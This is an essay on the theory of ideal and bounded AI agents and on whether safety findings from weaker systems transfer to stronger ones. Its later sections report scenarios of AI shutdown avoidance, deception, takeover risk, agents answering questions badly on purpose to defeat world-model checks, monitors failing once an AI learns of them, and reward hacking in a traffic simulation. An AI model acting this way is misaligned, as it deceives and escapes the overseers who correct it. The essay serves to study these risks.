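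Theorists call an agent *asymptotically optimal* if its performance approaches the best possible from the position it has reached. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (2011) distinguishes two forms. Strong asymptotic optimality requires the agent's shortfall to go to zero, so the agent must eventually stop exploring. Weak asymptotic optimality requires only the average shortfall to go to zero, so the agent may explore forever at a decreasing rate. For instance, an agent that tries something new at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, losing a full reward each time, will have done so 100 times by step 10,000, for an average loss of 1%. By step 1,000,000, the average is 0.1%.

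In 2010, Laurent Orseau disproved Hutter's conjecture that AIXI is at least weakly optimal in all computable environments. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* then showed that a similar agent with an added exploration component is weakly optimal in deterministic computable environments, but only for some ways of discounting future rewards. For others, no agent can explore enough to learn the environment without losing too much reward.

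In 2015, Leike and Hutter listed strong optimality as impossible, but the proof they cited covers only agents that never act at random. It does not apply to Inq, the agent introduced in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019), which explores at random and is more likely to do so when it expects to learn more about which environment it is in. Inq's performance approaches the optimum with probability 1 in every computable environment, provided it looks only a limited distance ahead. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) explains that this works because there is only a finite amount of information to gain, so the probability of exploring falls to zero as the agent's beliefs become accurate.

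These results are weaker than the word "optimal" suggests. The comparison is always with the best policy from the agent's current position, so an optimistic agent that has broken the machine still counts as optimal, because no action would now get it more reward. Leike and Hutter make the same point about traps, where rewards are low and the agent can't leave. They add that BayesExp, another agent with this kind of guarantee, has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

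An agent could therefore destroy everything of value within its reach and still satisfy such a theorem. The theorems also don't specify how long convergence takes. In 2003, Hutter described finite-time bounds on reward as the major theoretical challenge for AIXI.

### An agent outside its own world

AIXI interacts with its environment only by sending actions and receiving observations and rewards. Nothing in the environment can slow its calculations, read its plans or change its policy. Wyeth and Hutter compare it to someone playing a video game, who watches the screen and presses buttons but isn't part of the game. Real AI systems run on hardware inside the world they act on, where people can edit or unplug them. Researchers call such agents *embedded*.

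AIXI considers only computable environments, but AIXI itself is not computable. So none of the environments it considers can contain an exact copy of AIXI, whether that is the agent itself or a second one. The learning theorems assume that the true environment is one that AIXI considers, so they don't cover these cases.

It also affects the standard argument about shutdown. Hutter notes that a robot rewarded for its work has a reason to maintain itself, but may work perfectly until its battery is almost empty and then stop for good, with no chance to learn from the experience. He concludes that such a robot can't start from scratch and needs some built-in ability to survive. So an ideal learner with unlimited computation would need built-in knowledge or indirect evidence before it protected its power supply.

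The most direct repair, which Wyeth and Hutter call joint AIXI, is to make the agent predict its own actions too. It applies Solomonoff's weights to the whole sequence of actions, observations and rewards, as though a single program had produced it. Researchers had generally assumed that this would fail, but apparently nobody had analysed it in detail.

Wyeth and Hutter test joint AIXI in about the simplest environment possible. The agent outputs a 0 or a 1 and receives the same number as its reward. Ordinary AIXI learns this rule, but for some sequences of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never becomes reliably confident that the next reward will match the action. The probability it assigns to the whole correct sequence of rewards shrinks to zero.

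This failure is narrow because it requires an adversary to choose the actions, in a sequence that no computer program could produce. Joint AIXI chooses its own actions and might never choose those, so Wyeth and Hutter leave open whether it would behave well in reasonable environments. They also show that the predictor can learn every deterministic computable environment, even against an adversary, if its probabilities for the next symbol are rescaled to add up to 1. Without rescaling, the probabilities can add up to less than 1 because some programs stop producing output. Whether rescaling also works in environments that involve chance is unknown, and Wyeth and Hutter think it unlikely.

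A more sophisticated approach uses a *reflective oracle*, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. The oracle lets an AIXI-like agent consider worlds that contain agents like itself. Wyeth and Hutter consider this approach excellent, partly because an algorithm can approximate such an oracle ever more closely, but they see it as a serious limitation that the agent still has unlimited computation.

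### Agents that predict themselves

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser et al., 2025) builds on reflective oracles. Its agents form beliefs about whole universes, each of which includes the agent. Each agent is uncertain about its own future actions and the rest of the universe, and treats the actions it takes as evidence about both. If the true universe is among those the agent considers, a condition called a *grain of truth*, its predictions converge to the true probabilities. The paper proves that its idealized agents meet this condition, so each can predict others that are predicting it.

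Self-prediction changes what the ideal agent does. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose they get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, and if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In classical game theory, the rational choice is to defect, because a player gets more by defecting whatever the other player does. But an embedded agent playing against an exact copy of itself expects the copy to make the same choice, so it compares 3 with 1 and cooperates.

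The players don't have to be identical. If an agent believes that the other player will match its choice with probability s, then

cooperating is worth 3s

defecting is worth s + 5(1 − s) = 5 − 4s

so it cooperates when s is above 5/7, or about 71%. Meulemans and colleagues also prove that a preference for short programs leads an agent to expect some similarity between itself and its environment, because a universe containing similar agents takes fewer bits to describe.

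Philosophers disagree about whether an agent should treat its own choice as evidence in this way. For forecasting, it matters more that two ideal agents with unlimited computation can choose differently in the same game. Anyone who extrapolates from real systems to an ideal agent therefore has to decide which ideal agent those systems are approaching, and more computation doesn't settle that question.

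Meulemans and colleagues suggest that their agents are a good theoretical model for AI agents built on large pretrained models, which also predict both their observations and their own actions. The analogy is reasonable, and their agents are closer to current systems than AIXI is, but it is still an assumption needed to apply their theorems to those systems. The theorems require a grain of truth, and it would take separate evidence to show that a language model's implicit beliefs include anything close to the true universe.

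### Logical induction

AIXI is uncertain about which environment it is in, but not about mathematics, since it can calculate anything a program can. If someone gave it the product of two secret primes, as in the earlier example of the ticket on the smaller prime's last digit, it could easily find the factors. Hutter discusses a similar case involving encrypted messages, and says the theory deliberately separates how much information an agent needs from how much computation it needs.

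Real reasoners have to guess at facts they can't yet work out, and making those guesses fully coherent takes more computation than any machine has. *Logical Induction* (2016), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presents a computable algorithm that assigns probabilities to every statement in a formal language, such as that of arithmetic, and improves them over time.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues describe logical induction as a stock market in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017). Each statement has a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. The reasoner's probability for a statement is the price at which it will buy or sell the share that day. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader can make unlimited profits from it over time while risking only a limited amount. The traders can use any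 strategy that runs in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed to calculate each day's trades grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days so far.

Suppose the price of a statement A is 50 cents and the price of "not A" is 40 cents. A trader can buy both for 90 cents, and the pair is worth exactly $1 whether or not A is true. If this 10-cent gap appeared on infinitely many days, the trader's profits would grow without limit and the reasoner would not be a logical inductor. Gaps of 10 cents must therefore eventually stop appearing.

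Some statements can never be proved or disproved, so their shares might never pay out. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that logical induction deals with this by valuing a trader's holdings in every possible world that respects the basic rules of logic. In each of those worlds either A or "not A" is true, so a share in A and a share in "not A" are together worth $1 even if nobody ever settles the question.

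The same criterion also implies that a logical inductor learns patterns among mathematical statements, often long before it could check them by calculation. When the answers to a series of questions look random to every polynomial-time trader, it learns to use their frequency as its probability. If it faced an endless series of questions about secret primes, it should come to price "the smaller prime ends in 3" at about 25 cents. The person who chose the primes could still make money from it, because that person already knows the answers, which a trader would have to calculate from the product. A logical inductor also learns accurate beliefs about its own current beliefs, which AIXI can't do because it is outside the environment it models.

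None of this limits the errors on any particular day. In the example, the trader makes 10 cents from every day with a gap. The criterion permits a million such days, because the trader's total profit of $100,000 would still be finite. A logical inductor would still be a logical inductor if its prices for the first trillion days were replaced with nonsense. Solomonoff's theorem at least limits the total error for a process of known complexity, whereas the definition of a logical inductor sets no such limit.

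Logical induction therefore removes one of the two unrealistic assumptions behind AIXI's guarantees. The reasoner is computable, but the theorem still guarantees its coherence only in the limit of unlimited time. Turning the reasoner into an agent would require a further theory of how to act on its prices.

### What carries over to bounded agents

Hutter defends the study of ideal agents by arguing that a formal theory is often "a great step toward solving a problem", even if nobody can compute what it prescribes. He notes that Solomonoff's theory, which is also uncomputable, led to the minimum description length principle, a practical method of choosing the model that gives the shortest description of the data. AIXI could similarly serve as a standard for judging simpler agents.

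Impossibility results are a better reason to study the ideal. If unlimited computation can't guarantee that an agent will choose correctly between heaven and hell, less computation can't either. For every agent, weak or strong, at least one of Hutter's two environments carries at least a 50% chance of losing everything on the first move. This holds at every level of capability, and it has been proved without experiments.

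Positive results don't transfer in the same way. Hutter's chess example suggests that a scaled-down ideal agent would not be a good agent. He says that a player that uses the ideal player's exhaustive search for a realistic amount of time is very poor. Strong programs avoid most of that search. Agents in the intermediate range may likewise depend on shortcuts that the ideal agent doesn't need and that the theorems about it don't describe.

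Some behaviour may disappear in the limit. Computing power is a standard example of a convergent instrumental goal, because a bounded agent can usually plan better with more of it. AIXI already has unlimited computation from outside its environment, so it has no reason to acquire computers for its own thinking. Wyeth and Hutter say that, for the same reason, it is unclear how even the version of AIXI with a reflective oracle would treat recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly makes itself more capable. A real system that seeks more hardware or a faster successor will do so because its computation is limited, and the theory of AIXI does not include that limit.

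## A world-model theorem whose strength depends on capability

A theorem about limited agents has to specify how limited they are. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) does this for the old question of whether an AI system that can achieve many different goals must have learned how its surroundings work. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that it need not, because a machine that constantly senses and reacts can use the world itself as its model. A theorem published by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby in 1970 had seemed to prove the opposite. But as Richens and colleagues point out, it counts any deterministic rule for picking actions as a model, even one that picks the same action in every state.

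The new theorem bounds the error in a world model that an observer could recover from an agent's choices. The bound depends on two numbers that measure the agent's capability. The theorem makes no assumptions about how developers built or trained the agent, and it doesn't require the agent to obey any axioms of rationality.

### Goal depth, failure rate and world models

The environment is a Markov decision process without rewards, and the agent receives goals as instructions. The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Longer goals put several of these in order, and a goal can also consist of alternatives joined by "or".

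The *depth* of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The goal "clean the kitchen, then clean the living room, then return to the charger" has a depth of 3, even if the robot needs thousands of movements to achieve it. Letting the robot clean the rooms in either order adds a second sequence but leaves the depth at 3.

The *failure rate*, δ, compares the agent with the best possible one. An agent has a maximum failure rate of δ at depth n if, for every goal up to that depth,

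P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves it)

δ bounds an agent's regret as a fraction of the best agent's success rate. If the best agent would achieve a goal 60% of the time, an agent with a δ of 0.1 must achieve it at least 54% of the time. A perfect agent has a δ of 0, and every agent meets the bound when δ is 1.

A *world model* here is a set of estimates of the environment's transition probabilities, with a limit on how wrong each one can be. Richens and colleagues prove that an observer can recover such estimates from the agent's policy. If P is the true probability that an action in some state leads to some other state, then

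error in the estimate of P ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

The bound shrinks as the agent handles deeper goals or fails less often, so having an accurate world model is a graded property with a stated bound. Unlike the guarantees for AIXI and logical induction, this bound applies to agents of finite capability.

### How choices reveal probabilities

Suppose a door sticks and opens only 70% of the time when a robot pushes it. An observer who doesn't know that rate gives the robot a goal with two alternatives. It can press a red button, then push the door ten times and have it open at most k times. Or it can press a blue button, then push the door ten times and have it open *more* than k times. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so it can only improve its chance of success by choosing the right button.

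When k is 6, the red alternative has a 35% chance of success and the blue one 65%. When k is 7, red has 62% and blue 38%. A perfect agent therefore presses blue for every k up to 6 and red from 7 onwards. The observer can try each k in turn, find the switch at 7, and conclude that the door opens about seven times in ten. The robot never has to push the door, because the observer needs to see only its first action.

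An imperfect agent may choose the worse alternative if the two are close. With a δ of 0.1, the robot still has to switch at 7, because at both 6 and 7 the worse alternative is much less than 90% as likely as the better one. With a δ of 0.5, it could switch anywhere from 6 to 8, so the observer's estimate could be anything from 0.6 to 0.8.

Ten pushes require a depth of 21, since the button is one sub-goal and each push adds two (pushing the door and getting the required result). In general, N attempts require a depth of 2N + 1. Repeating the procedure for every action in every state gives the observer a model of the whole environment.

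Richens and colleagues claim only that the policy contains this information, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem would also hold for an enormous lookup table with good answers to all the observer's questions.

### How informative the bound is

When P is 0.5, the bound takes these values:

| Goal depth (n) | Failure rate (δ) | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.71 |
| 51 | 0.1 | 0.105 |
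| 51 | 0.9 | 0.32 |
| 5,001 | 0.1 | 0.011 |
| 5,001 | 0.9 | 0.032 |

The first value is useless because an estimate of a probability of 0.5 cannot be wrong by more than 0.5. The procedure requires a depth of at least 3, which allows one push of the door. At that depth, the bound for a perfect agent is exactly 0.5, so it still rules out no estimate.

Greater depth can make up for a lower success rate. The theorem guarantees a more accurate model for an agent that achieves a tenth of the best possible success rate at depth 5,001 than for one that achieves nine-tenths of it at depth 51. For any fixed δ below 1, the error approaches zero as the depth increases.

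The theorem guarantees less about rare events. If P is 0.001, the error bound at depth 51 with a δ of 0.1 is about 0.0067, nearly seven times P itself, so the agent's policy may treat the event as impossible. A guarantee that the estimate is within 10% of P would require a depth of about 222,000. An agent could therefore be competent at fairly long tasks and still know little about uncommon accidents.

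For agents that are nearly perfect, the paper's appendix gives a sharper result. With N attempts, the error is at most approximately

δ × √(πP(1 − P) / (8N)) + 3/N

The general bound relies on Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for any distribution but is often loose. The sharper bound treats the number of successes in many attempts as roughly following a bell curve. It is valid only when δ is small and N × P(1 − P) is large.

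With δ = 0.1 and P = 0.5, the sharper result gives about 0.0018 at depth 5,001, a sixth of the general bound. At depth 51 it gives 0.13, which is worse than the general bound's 0.105. For a perfect agent only the 3/N term remains, so goals 100 times deeper reduce the error by a factor of about 100, compared with 10 under the general bound.

### Agents that look one step ahead

Richens and colleagues prove a second theorem about agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent can be perfect at every goal about the next state even when its policy can't be used to bound the transition probabilities.

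For example, a robot might always pull whichever of two levers is more likely to light a lamp straight away. An observer can learn which lever is better but not the probabilities, because the robot would make the same choice whether they were 0.9 and 0.8 or 0.2 and 0.1. The proof uses an extreme case in which all actions have the same effects. Every policy is then optimal for immediate goals, so observing the agent's policy can't rule out any value for a transition probability.

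An agent therefore needs a world model only if it pursues goals with more than one sub-goal. Above that threshold, the required accuracy rises gradually. A short-sighted agent might still have an accurate world model, but its success at immediate goals isn't evidence of one.

### An experiment with agents that break the assumptions

Richens and colleagues tested the method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Each action in each state could lead to at most five states. They trained agents on between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement, with ten agents for each amount of training. They then queried the agents with goals whose maximum depths ranged from 10 to 600.

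They used a simpler procedure that offers the agent a choice between two streaks, such as the door opening ten times in a row or staying shut four times in a row. The table gives the average error in the transition probabilities they recovered.

| Steps of training | Depth 10 | Depth 50 | Depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

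Every agent had a failure rate of 1 on some goals at every depth, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about any of them. Agents with more training could handle deeper goals. The procedure still worked, and its average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the greatest depth at which an agent's *average* failure rate was at most 4%.

An agent with a good model can fail badly on streaks because small errors compound. Suppose a robot thinks the sticky door opens 72% of the time instead of 70%, and has to choose between aiming for 50 openings in a row and 13 failures to open in a row. It estimates that the openings are slightly more likely, so it aims for those. The failures are actually about nine times as likely, which gives the robot a failure rate of 0.89 on this goal although its belief is wrong by only 0.02. Both streaks are so rare that even the best agent would succeed less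 than once in a million attempts. The worst-case failure rate is therefore a poor summary of how much an agent knows.

Testing the agents on deeper goals eventually stopped improving the estimates, probably because the procedure had already recovered what the agents had learned. Training for 10,000 steps gives an agent about 100 trials of each action in each state. If five outcomes are equally likely, estimating their probabilities from 100 trials leaves an average error of about 0.03, which matches the error in the procedure's estimates.

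However, all the agents were model-based, meaning that each explicitly estimated the transition probabilities from its experience and used them to choose its actions. The procedure had no access to those estimates, but it was recovering a model that the researchers had built into the agent. The experiment is good evidence that the method tolerates broken assumptions, but it doesn't test whether a world model forms in an agent that nobody designed to have one. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment on agents trained only to pick good actions.

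### What the theorem assumes

Richens and colleagues assume that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that its transition probabilities never change, and that the agent can always see which state it is in. They also assume that the agent's policy is deterministic, so it never chooses at random.

The theorem also assumes that every state can be reached from every other state. The proof depends on this because the robot must always be able to go back and push the door again. A permanent off-switch breaks the assumption, as do Hutter's heaven and hell. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the coffee robot's environment, and it can't establish that a capable agent knows what its off-switch does.

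The assumption about competence is also demanding because it covers every goal up to depth n, and the number of such goals grows doubly exponentially with n (the exponent itself grows exponentially). The proof uses only a small fraction of these goals, but they are unwieldy. Stating the goal about 25 pushes of the door requires listing every possible sequence of successes and failures, about 34 million in all.

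δ is hard to measure for a real system because nobody can calculate how well the best possible agent would do at most real tasks. A success rate does give an upper bound. If an agent achieves a goal 60% of the time, its δ for that goal is at most 0.4, however good the best agent is. But near the point where the robot switches buttons, even a perfect agent succeeds only a little more than half the time, so success rates alone can't show that δ is much below 0.5 on the goals that matter most for the proof.

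Richens and colleagues suggest that people could use the method to extract world models from capable systems and check whether the systems' plans are safe. The bound holds only if the system answers the observer's questions as competently as it pursues its other goals. If it deliberately chose badly when questioned, it would have a high failure rate on the goals used to question it, and the bound would no longer apply.

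### Randomness and hidden states

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, by Cifuentes (2026) of the research group Dovetail, removes two of the assumptions.

The first extension allows agents to choose at random, but it requires δ to be below 1/2. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between the red and blue buttons would always achieve at least half the best possible success rate, so it would meet the condition at a δ of 1/2 without knowing anything about the door. Below 1/2, an observer can still recover a model by finding when the agent starts to favour the other button. The bound is looser than for a deterministic agent. With a P of 0.5 and a δ of 0.1, it is about 0.19 at depth 51 and 0.013 at depth 5,001.

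The second extension shows that the same bound holds when the agent can't fully see the current state, and, surprisingly, even when every state looks the same. Cifuentes gives several explanations, which also show how little the extension requires of an agent. The goals still refer to the hidden states, so an agent can achieve one without realizing it. The goals also have no time limit, so after its first action the agent can do no better than move at random until it reaches the right place. It only needs to understand which alternative is more likely to succeed.

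Cifuentes notes that the result might fail if agents were penalized for taking longer. It does fail for goals about what the agent observes, because an agent that always sees the same thing can achieve those goals perfectly without knowing how the hidden states change. So how much an agent has to know about the parts of the world it can't see depends on whether its goals concern those parts.

Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough if the agent is deterministic, and that they give a smaller error when the goals are very deep. Each goal lets the agent choose between two streaks, one of openings and one of failures. If a perfect agent prefers three openings in a row to a single failure, but a single failure to four openings in a row, then P³ ≥ 1 − P ≥ P⁴, which puts P between 0.68 and 0.72. These two goals need a depth of only 9. The error shrinks in proportion to (log n)/n,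 provided δ is below 1/2.

Results like these belong to what the LessWrong post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* calls the selection theorems agenda, which aims to prove that agents selected by some criterion must have some property. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) uses low *average* regret as the criterion and proves that agents meeting it must have world models and memory that works like a set of beliefs. Average regret is a better fit for agents like those in the experiment, which knew a lot but failed completely at a few goals.

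Different kinds of capability can also require different knowledge. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned what causes what. Suppose a switch turns on a lamp and a buzzer together. To achieve goals that involve either one, an agent needs to know only what pressing the switch does. If someone removes the lamp, the agent also needs to know whether the buzzer was getting its power through the lamp. Two agents with the same n and δ in the original environment could therefore differ in whether they cope with the change.

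### When agents agree about what to notice

The world-model theorem takes the list of states as given. An agent with limited memory has to ignore some differences between situations, and two agents might ignore different ones. According to the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, a wide variety of agents will learn the same concepts. If this is true at every level of capability, people who learn to recognize these concepts in weaker AI systems should find them in stronger ones.

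A simple model shows how agreement between agents can depend on capability. An agent sees a situation, records one of k signals, and picks an action using only that signal. Its capability is k, the number of signals it can use. If every agent would choose to record the same information regardless of its goals, that information is a shared abstraction.

Agents agree to some extent at every level of capability. The statistician David Blackwell proved that one way of recording information is at least as good as another for every utility function if and only if an agent could produce the second record from the first by discarding information or adding noise. Knowing both the shape and the colour of a box is therefore never worse than knowing only its shape. But the theorem doesn't rank knowing only the shape against knowing only the colour.

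Suppose robots have to open boxes that come in four shapes and five colours, with all 20 combinations equally common. A robot that opens a box can choose any prize. Each shape has a key that jams 1% of the time, and each colour has a key that never jams.

A robot with four signals should record the shape, which gets it a prize 99% of the time. If it recorded the colour instead, it would have to use one signal for two colours and would succeed only 80% of the time. A robot with five signals should record the colour, because it then always succeeds. If it recorded the shape and used the spare signal for one of the colours, it would succeed 99.2% of the time.

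At each level, all the robots store the same property of a box, whichever prize they are meant to get. The four-signal robots store its shape and the five-signal robots store its colour, which can't be inferred from its shape. Someone who had learned to read shapes in a four-signal robot's memory would find none in a five-signal robot's memory.

Agreement can also disappear as capability rises. Suppose there are now ten colours, making 40 boxes, and each colour corresponds to one of ten prizes. The shape keys work as before. Instead of colour keys, each box has its own key, which never jams but releases only the prize for that box's colour.

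Robots with four signals still all record the shape. A robot with five signals should use the fifth for a single box in the colour of its favourite prize, which raises its success rate from 99% to 99.025%. Robots that want different prizes will use it for different boxes, so no single way of using five signals is best for all of them. The same approach is best for every robot again only when they have 40 signals and can identify every box.

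The keys and boxes are contrived to produce these results, and the model assumes that every robot makes perfect use of its signals. We don't know how often real environments behave this way. The drawbacks of using more memory also matter. If each signal beyond the fourth lowered a robot's success rate by a tenth of a percentage point, no robot in the second world would use a fifth, and robots with very different capacities would all keep recording shapes. In the first world, the fifth signal would still be worth using, and the robots that could use it would switch to colours.

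## What tests on weaker systems can show about stronger ones

Someone who had learned to read the memory of a four-signal robot would misread a five-signal one, but could discover the mistake and correct it. Engineers usually improve their methods by finding and correcting mistakes like this. The main argument for relying on theory instead is about AI systems so capable that nobody could correct a mistake about them.

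In *A central AI alignment problem*, Soares (2022) predicts a "sharp left turn", when an AI system will at some point become skilled in fields far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering, but the safety properties its developers had observed will not carry over. In his example, a fictional company successfully trains an AI to let certain characters remove it from video games, and concludes that making an AI accept shutdown is easy. After the turn, the AI wants to avoid shutdown and will deceive people if that helps.

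Yudkowsky made a similar argument the same year in *AGI Ruin*, an essay about artificial general intelligence (AGI), and the two men later wrote a book together, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Their case, with a sixth step that they don't themselves take, goes roughly like this:

1. Above some level of capability, an AI system could overpower the people running it, so they could not recover from a serious failure.
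2. Developers can therefore test safety methods only on systems that are not yet able to overpower them.
3. Many relevant conditions change when a system crosses that level, and some problems first appear then.
4. By default, a system's skills carry over to the new conditions better than the goals and restraints that its developers trained into it.
5. So a method that developers have checked only on weaker systems will probably fail, unless they have a reason to trust it that doesn't depend on what has changed.
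6. A result that holds at every level of capability could supply that reason.

The first premise is disputed. A Lawfare review of the book lists questions it leaves open, including whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) gives the analogy of deciding whom to trust with a billion dollars. Lending someone ten dollars first is a poor test, because an intelligent person can work out which sum is worth stealing.

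The third premise allows for some preparation. *AGI Ruin* accepts that developers could deliberately produce a problem early to study it. They would have to foresee the problem, reproduce it in the right form, and find a solution that still works later. Yudkowsky doubts that they could do this for every dangerous problem.

Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. Soares argues that many kinds of training teach a system the same lessons about thinking accurately, because those lessons are useful for any goal, but that nothing similar pulls the system towards the goal its developers wanted. Yudkowsky adds that a false belief leads to wrong predictions, which training corrects, whereas a goal that matches the intended one in every training case produces no error to correct. Both cite human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left more descendants, and this gave humans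 appetites for food and sex. Once people were clever enough, they invented contraception, which lets them have sex without having children.

*“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalizes further than capabilities. One reason is that judging an outcome is often easier than bringing it about, so a system could learn what people want before it could achieve much of it. The review suggests that the two sides disagree partly because they assume different amounts of human supervision. If so, the fourth premise could hold for an AI working alone but not for the same AI under close supervision.

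Soares and Yudkowsky stop before the sixth step. Soares calls the pursuit of provable safety guarantees for AGI "silly". Yudkowsky denies ever proposing to get everything right from pure theory, and says mathematics can't prove an AI safe even in principle. He concludes that nobody should build superintelligence with anything like current methods. The sixth step is closer to Dovetail's hopes for mathematics about agents.

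### Theorists extrapolate too

Even with a theorem that covers every agent in a class, developers need evidence that future systems will belong to that class. Suppose a mathematician proves that every agent with a certain internal structure accepts shutdown, and developers find this structure in their current model. The next model may lack it, or the current one may lose it in further training. Developers who rely on the theorem for future systems are still extrapolating from the current model, though from its structure rather than its behaviour.

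A theorist can answer that this is still progress, because developers have one condition to check instead of having to hope that good behaviour will continue in every situation. They may also be able to check it before they switch the next model on. How much this helps depends on the condition. Hutter's heaven-and-hell result requires only that the agent doesn't know which environment it is in, which people can often establish without studying the agent. A condition about an agent's goals is much harder to check, and evidence about it from weak systems is open to the same doubts as evidence about their behaviour. The more substantive assumptions about goals that Thorstad calls for would make the theorems more informative, but would also leave more to check.

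Predicting how weaker agents behave from how an ideal optimizer would behave is also extrapolation. The patient robot's tendency to avoid shutdown could rise or fall as its planning improves, so knowing what it would do with ideal planning doesn't tell us what it would do with weaker planning.

Soares has an answer to this, because his argument doesn't need an ideal agent. He observes that humans are far better than chimpanzees at an enormous range of skills, even though humans "aren't all that lawful in an absolute sense". A system could therefore be dangerous long before it resembled a perfect optimizer. But theorems about perfect optimizers are then less useful, because they guarantee little about systems in the intermediate range, where the first dangerous ones would be.

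Physicists have also made serious errors when they applied good theories to new conditions. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes Castle Bravo, an American thermonuclear test in 1954. The bomb's designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and got 15.

Yudkowsky's own example is the Mars Observer, a space probe that NASA lost in 1993 after 330 days in flight. Investigators' best guess was that fuel vapours had leaked past a valve, built up in zero gravity during the flight and exploded when the engine restarted. He uses it to show that tests on Earth can't reproduce everything that happens in space. But he also points out that the engineers knew the relevant physics almost exactly, so the loss is an equally good reason to be wary of relying on theory.

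### Findings that have carried over

In a 2022 series of essays, the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt argued that larger AI systems often develop abilities that nobody would have predicted from smaller ones, so people who only extend current trends will be surprised. He also argued that many experimental findings still hold after such changes.

One case Steinhardt gives is adversarial examples, which are inputs with small, deliberate changes that cause a neural network to make mistakes. Researchers discovered them in 2013. Networks changed greatly afterward, but Steinhardt knew of none that was immune, and the main partial remedy was still to train networks on such inputs.

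He also cites a group of biologists who chose to study viruses that infect bacteria. Their discoveries helped found molecular biology, though some colleagues had doubted that studying anything so simple could help explain complex organisms. Most of the essential findings from bacteria also apply to humans, who have about 30 trillion cells.

One objection is that bacteria and humans share ancestors, while a future AI system might have a very different design from current ones. Steinhardt replies that shared ancestry didn't make the result obvious in advance, since gene regulation, for instance, works somewhat differently in bacteria and humans. One of his readers also objected that the biologists already knew a lot about the complex organisms they wanted to explain. Aliens who had studied only bacteria might predict that humans reproduce by splitting in two.

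Unlike bacteria, a deceptive AI might also behave differently when it can tell that researchers are watching. Steinhardt agrees that researchers couldn't rely on measurements of a deceptive AI much smarter than they are. He would try to prevent such a system from arising, and he thinks experiments on how training shapes a model could help.

*Anchor Weights for ML*, from the same series, assigns rough weights to different guides to the future of machine learning. Current systems get 4, complex systems 3, thought experiments 2 and evolution 0.5. Including several smaller weights, the total is 10.7, so current systems account for 37% and evolution about 5%. Yudkowsky gives evolution far more weight because he regards it as the only known case of an optimization process producing general intelligence. Neither a proof nor another benchmark result would directly settle whether current systems or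 evolution is the better guide.

### How many conditions change at once

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* compares AI development to climbing a ladder. Each rung brings a larger reward, but the top one explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung that is. *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* objects that experience with AI so far doesn't suggest a single fatal threshold. A reply to the review argues that gradual progress makes no difference, because developers still have to apply methods developed on weaker systems, whose failures they can study, to systems whose failures would kill them.

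This is true, but less has to carry over at each step if the steps in capability are smaller. It also matters which capability is increasing. Redwood Research's *Why do misalignment risks increase as AIs get more capable?* separates three reasons for rising risk. More capable AIs may be more likely to work against their developers, developers will give them more freedom and more important jobs, and the AIs will be better able to gain power if they try. If the overall risk were the product of three such factors, doubling each would multiply it by eight.

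The post gives rough guesses of the risk from AIs whose developers take no special precautions against hidden misalignment. The risk is equivalent to a 0.25% chance of AI takeover for AIs that triple the pace of AI research, 5% for AIs that multiply it by ten, and 25% for AIs only just able to do all of the research. The author expects serious misalignment to become plausible well before the overall risk is high, which would give researchers time to study it in systems that couldn't yet take over. He is less confident that it would become plausible that early if models continue to reason in readable text, although he thinks the risk would then be lower.

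In an online exchange, Yudkowsky illustrated why he expects the study of weaker systems to fall short. Suppose 24 relevant conditions change between the systems that researchers can safely study and the ones that could kill them. Researchers notice early signs of 12 changes, deliberately produce 6 more, and miss the other 6. The missed changes cause a third of their safety methods to fail, and everyone dies.

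Whether everyone dies in this story depends on how the methods work together. Suppose there are six, and each independently has a two-thirds chance of still working after the changes. The probability that all six still work is (2/3)⁶, or about 9%, and the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1/3)⁶, or about 99.9%. Developers need all six if each guards against a different danger, but only one if each is an alarm that would detect any attempted takeover in time for people to stop it.

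Whether the alarms fail independently matters just as much. If all six work only while the AI is unaware of them, they could all fail once it learns about them. The developers would then have little more protection than a single alarm provides.

### Trends that bend or reverse

A trend across model sizes can change suddenly. Pan and colleagues studied reinforcement learning with faulty rewards in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022). In one of their simulations, an AI controlled a car joining a motorway. The reward was the average speed of all the cars, although the designers' real aim was to shorten the average journey. Smaller networks merged into the traffic. Larger ones stopped the car on the slip road, because merging slowed everyone else down.

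A made-up example shows how this raises the reward. If ten cars travel a kilometre at 15 metres per second, their average speed is 15 metres per second and each takes 67 seconds. If one car stays still for an hour while the other nine travel at 25 metres per second, the average speed rises to 22.5, but the average journey time is already more than six minutes. Someone who had tested only the smaller networks would have concluded that the reward was good.

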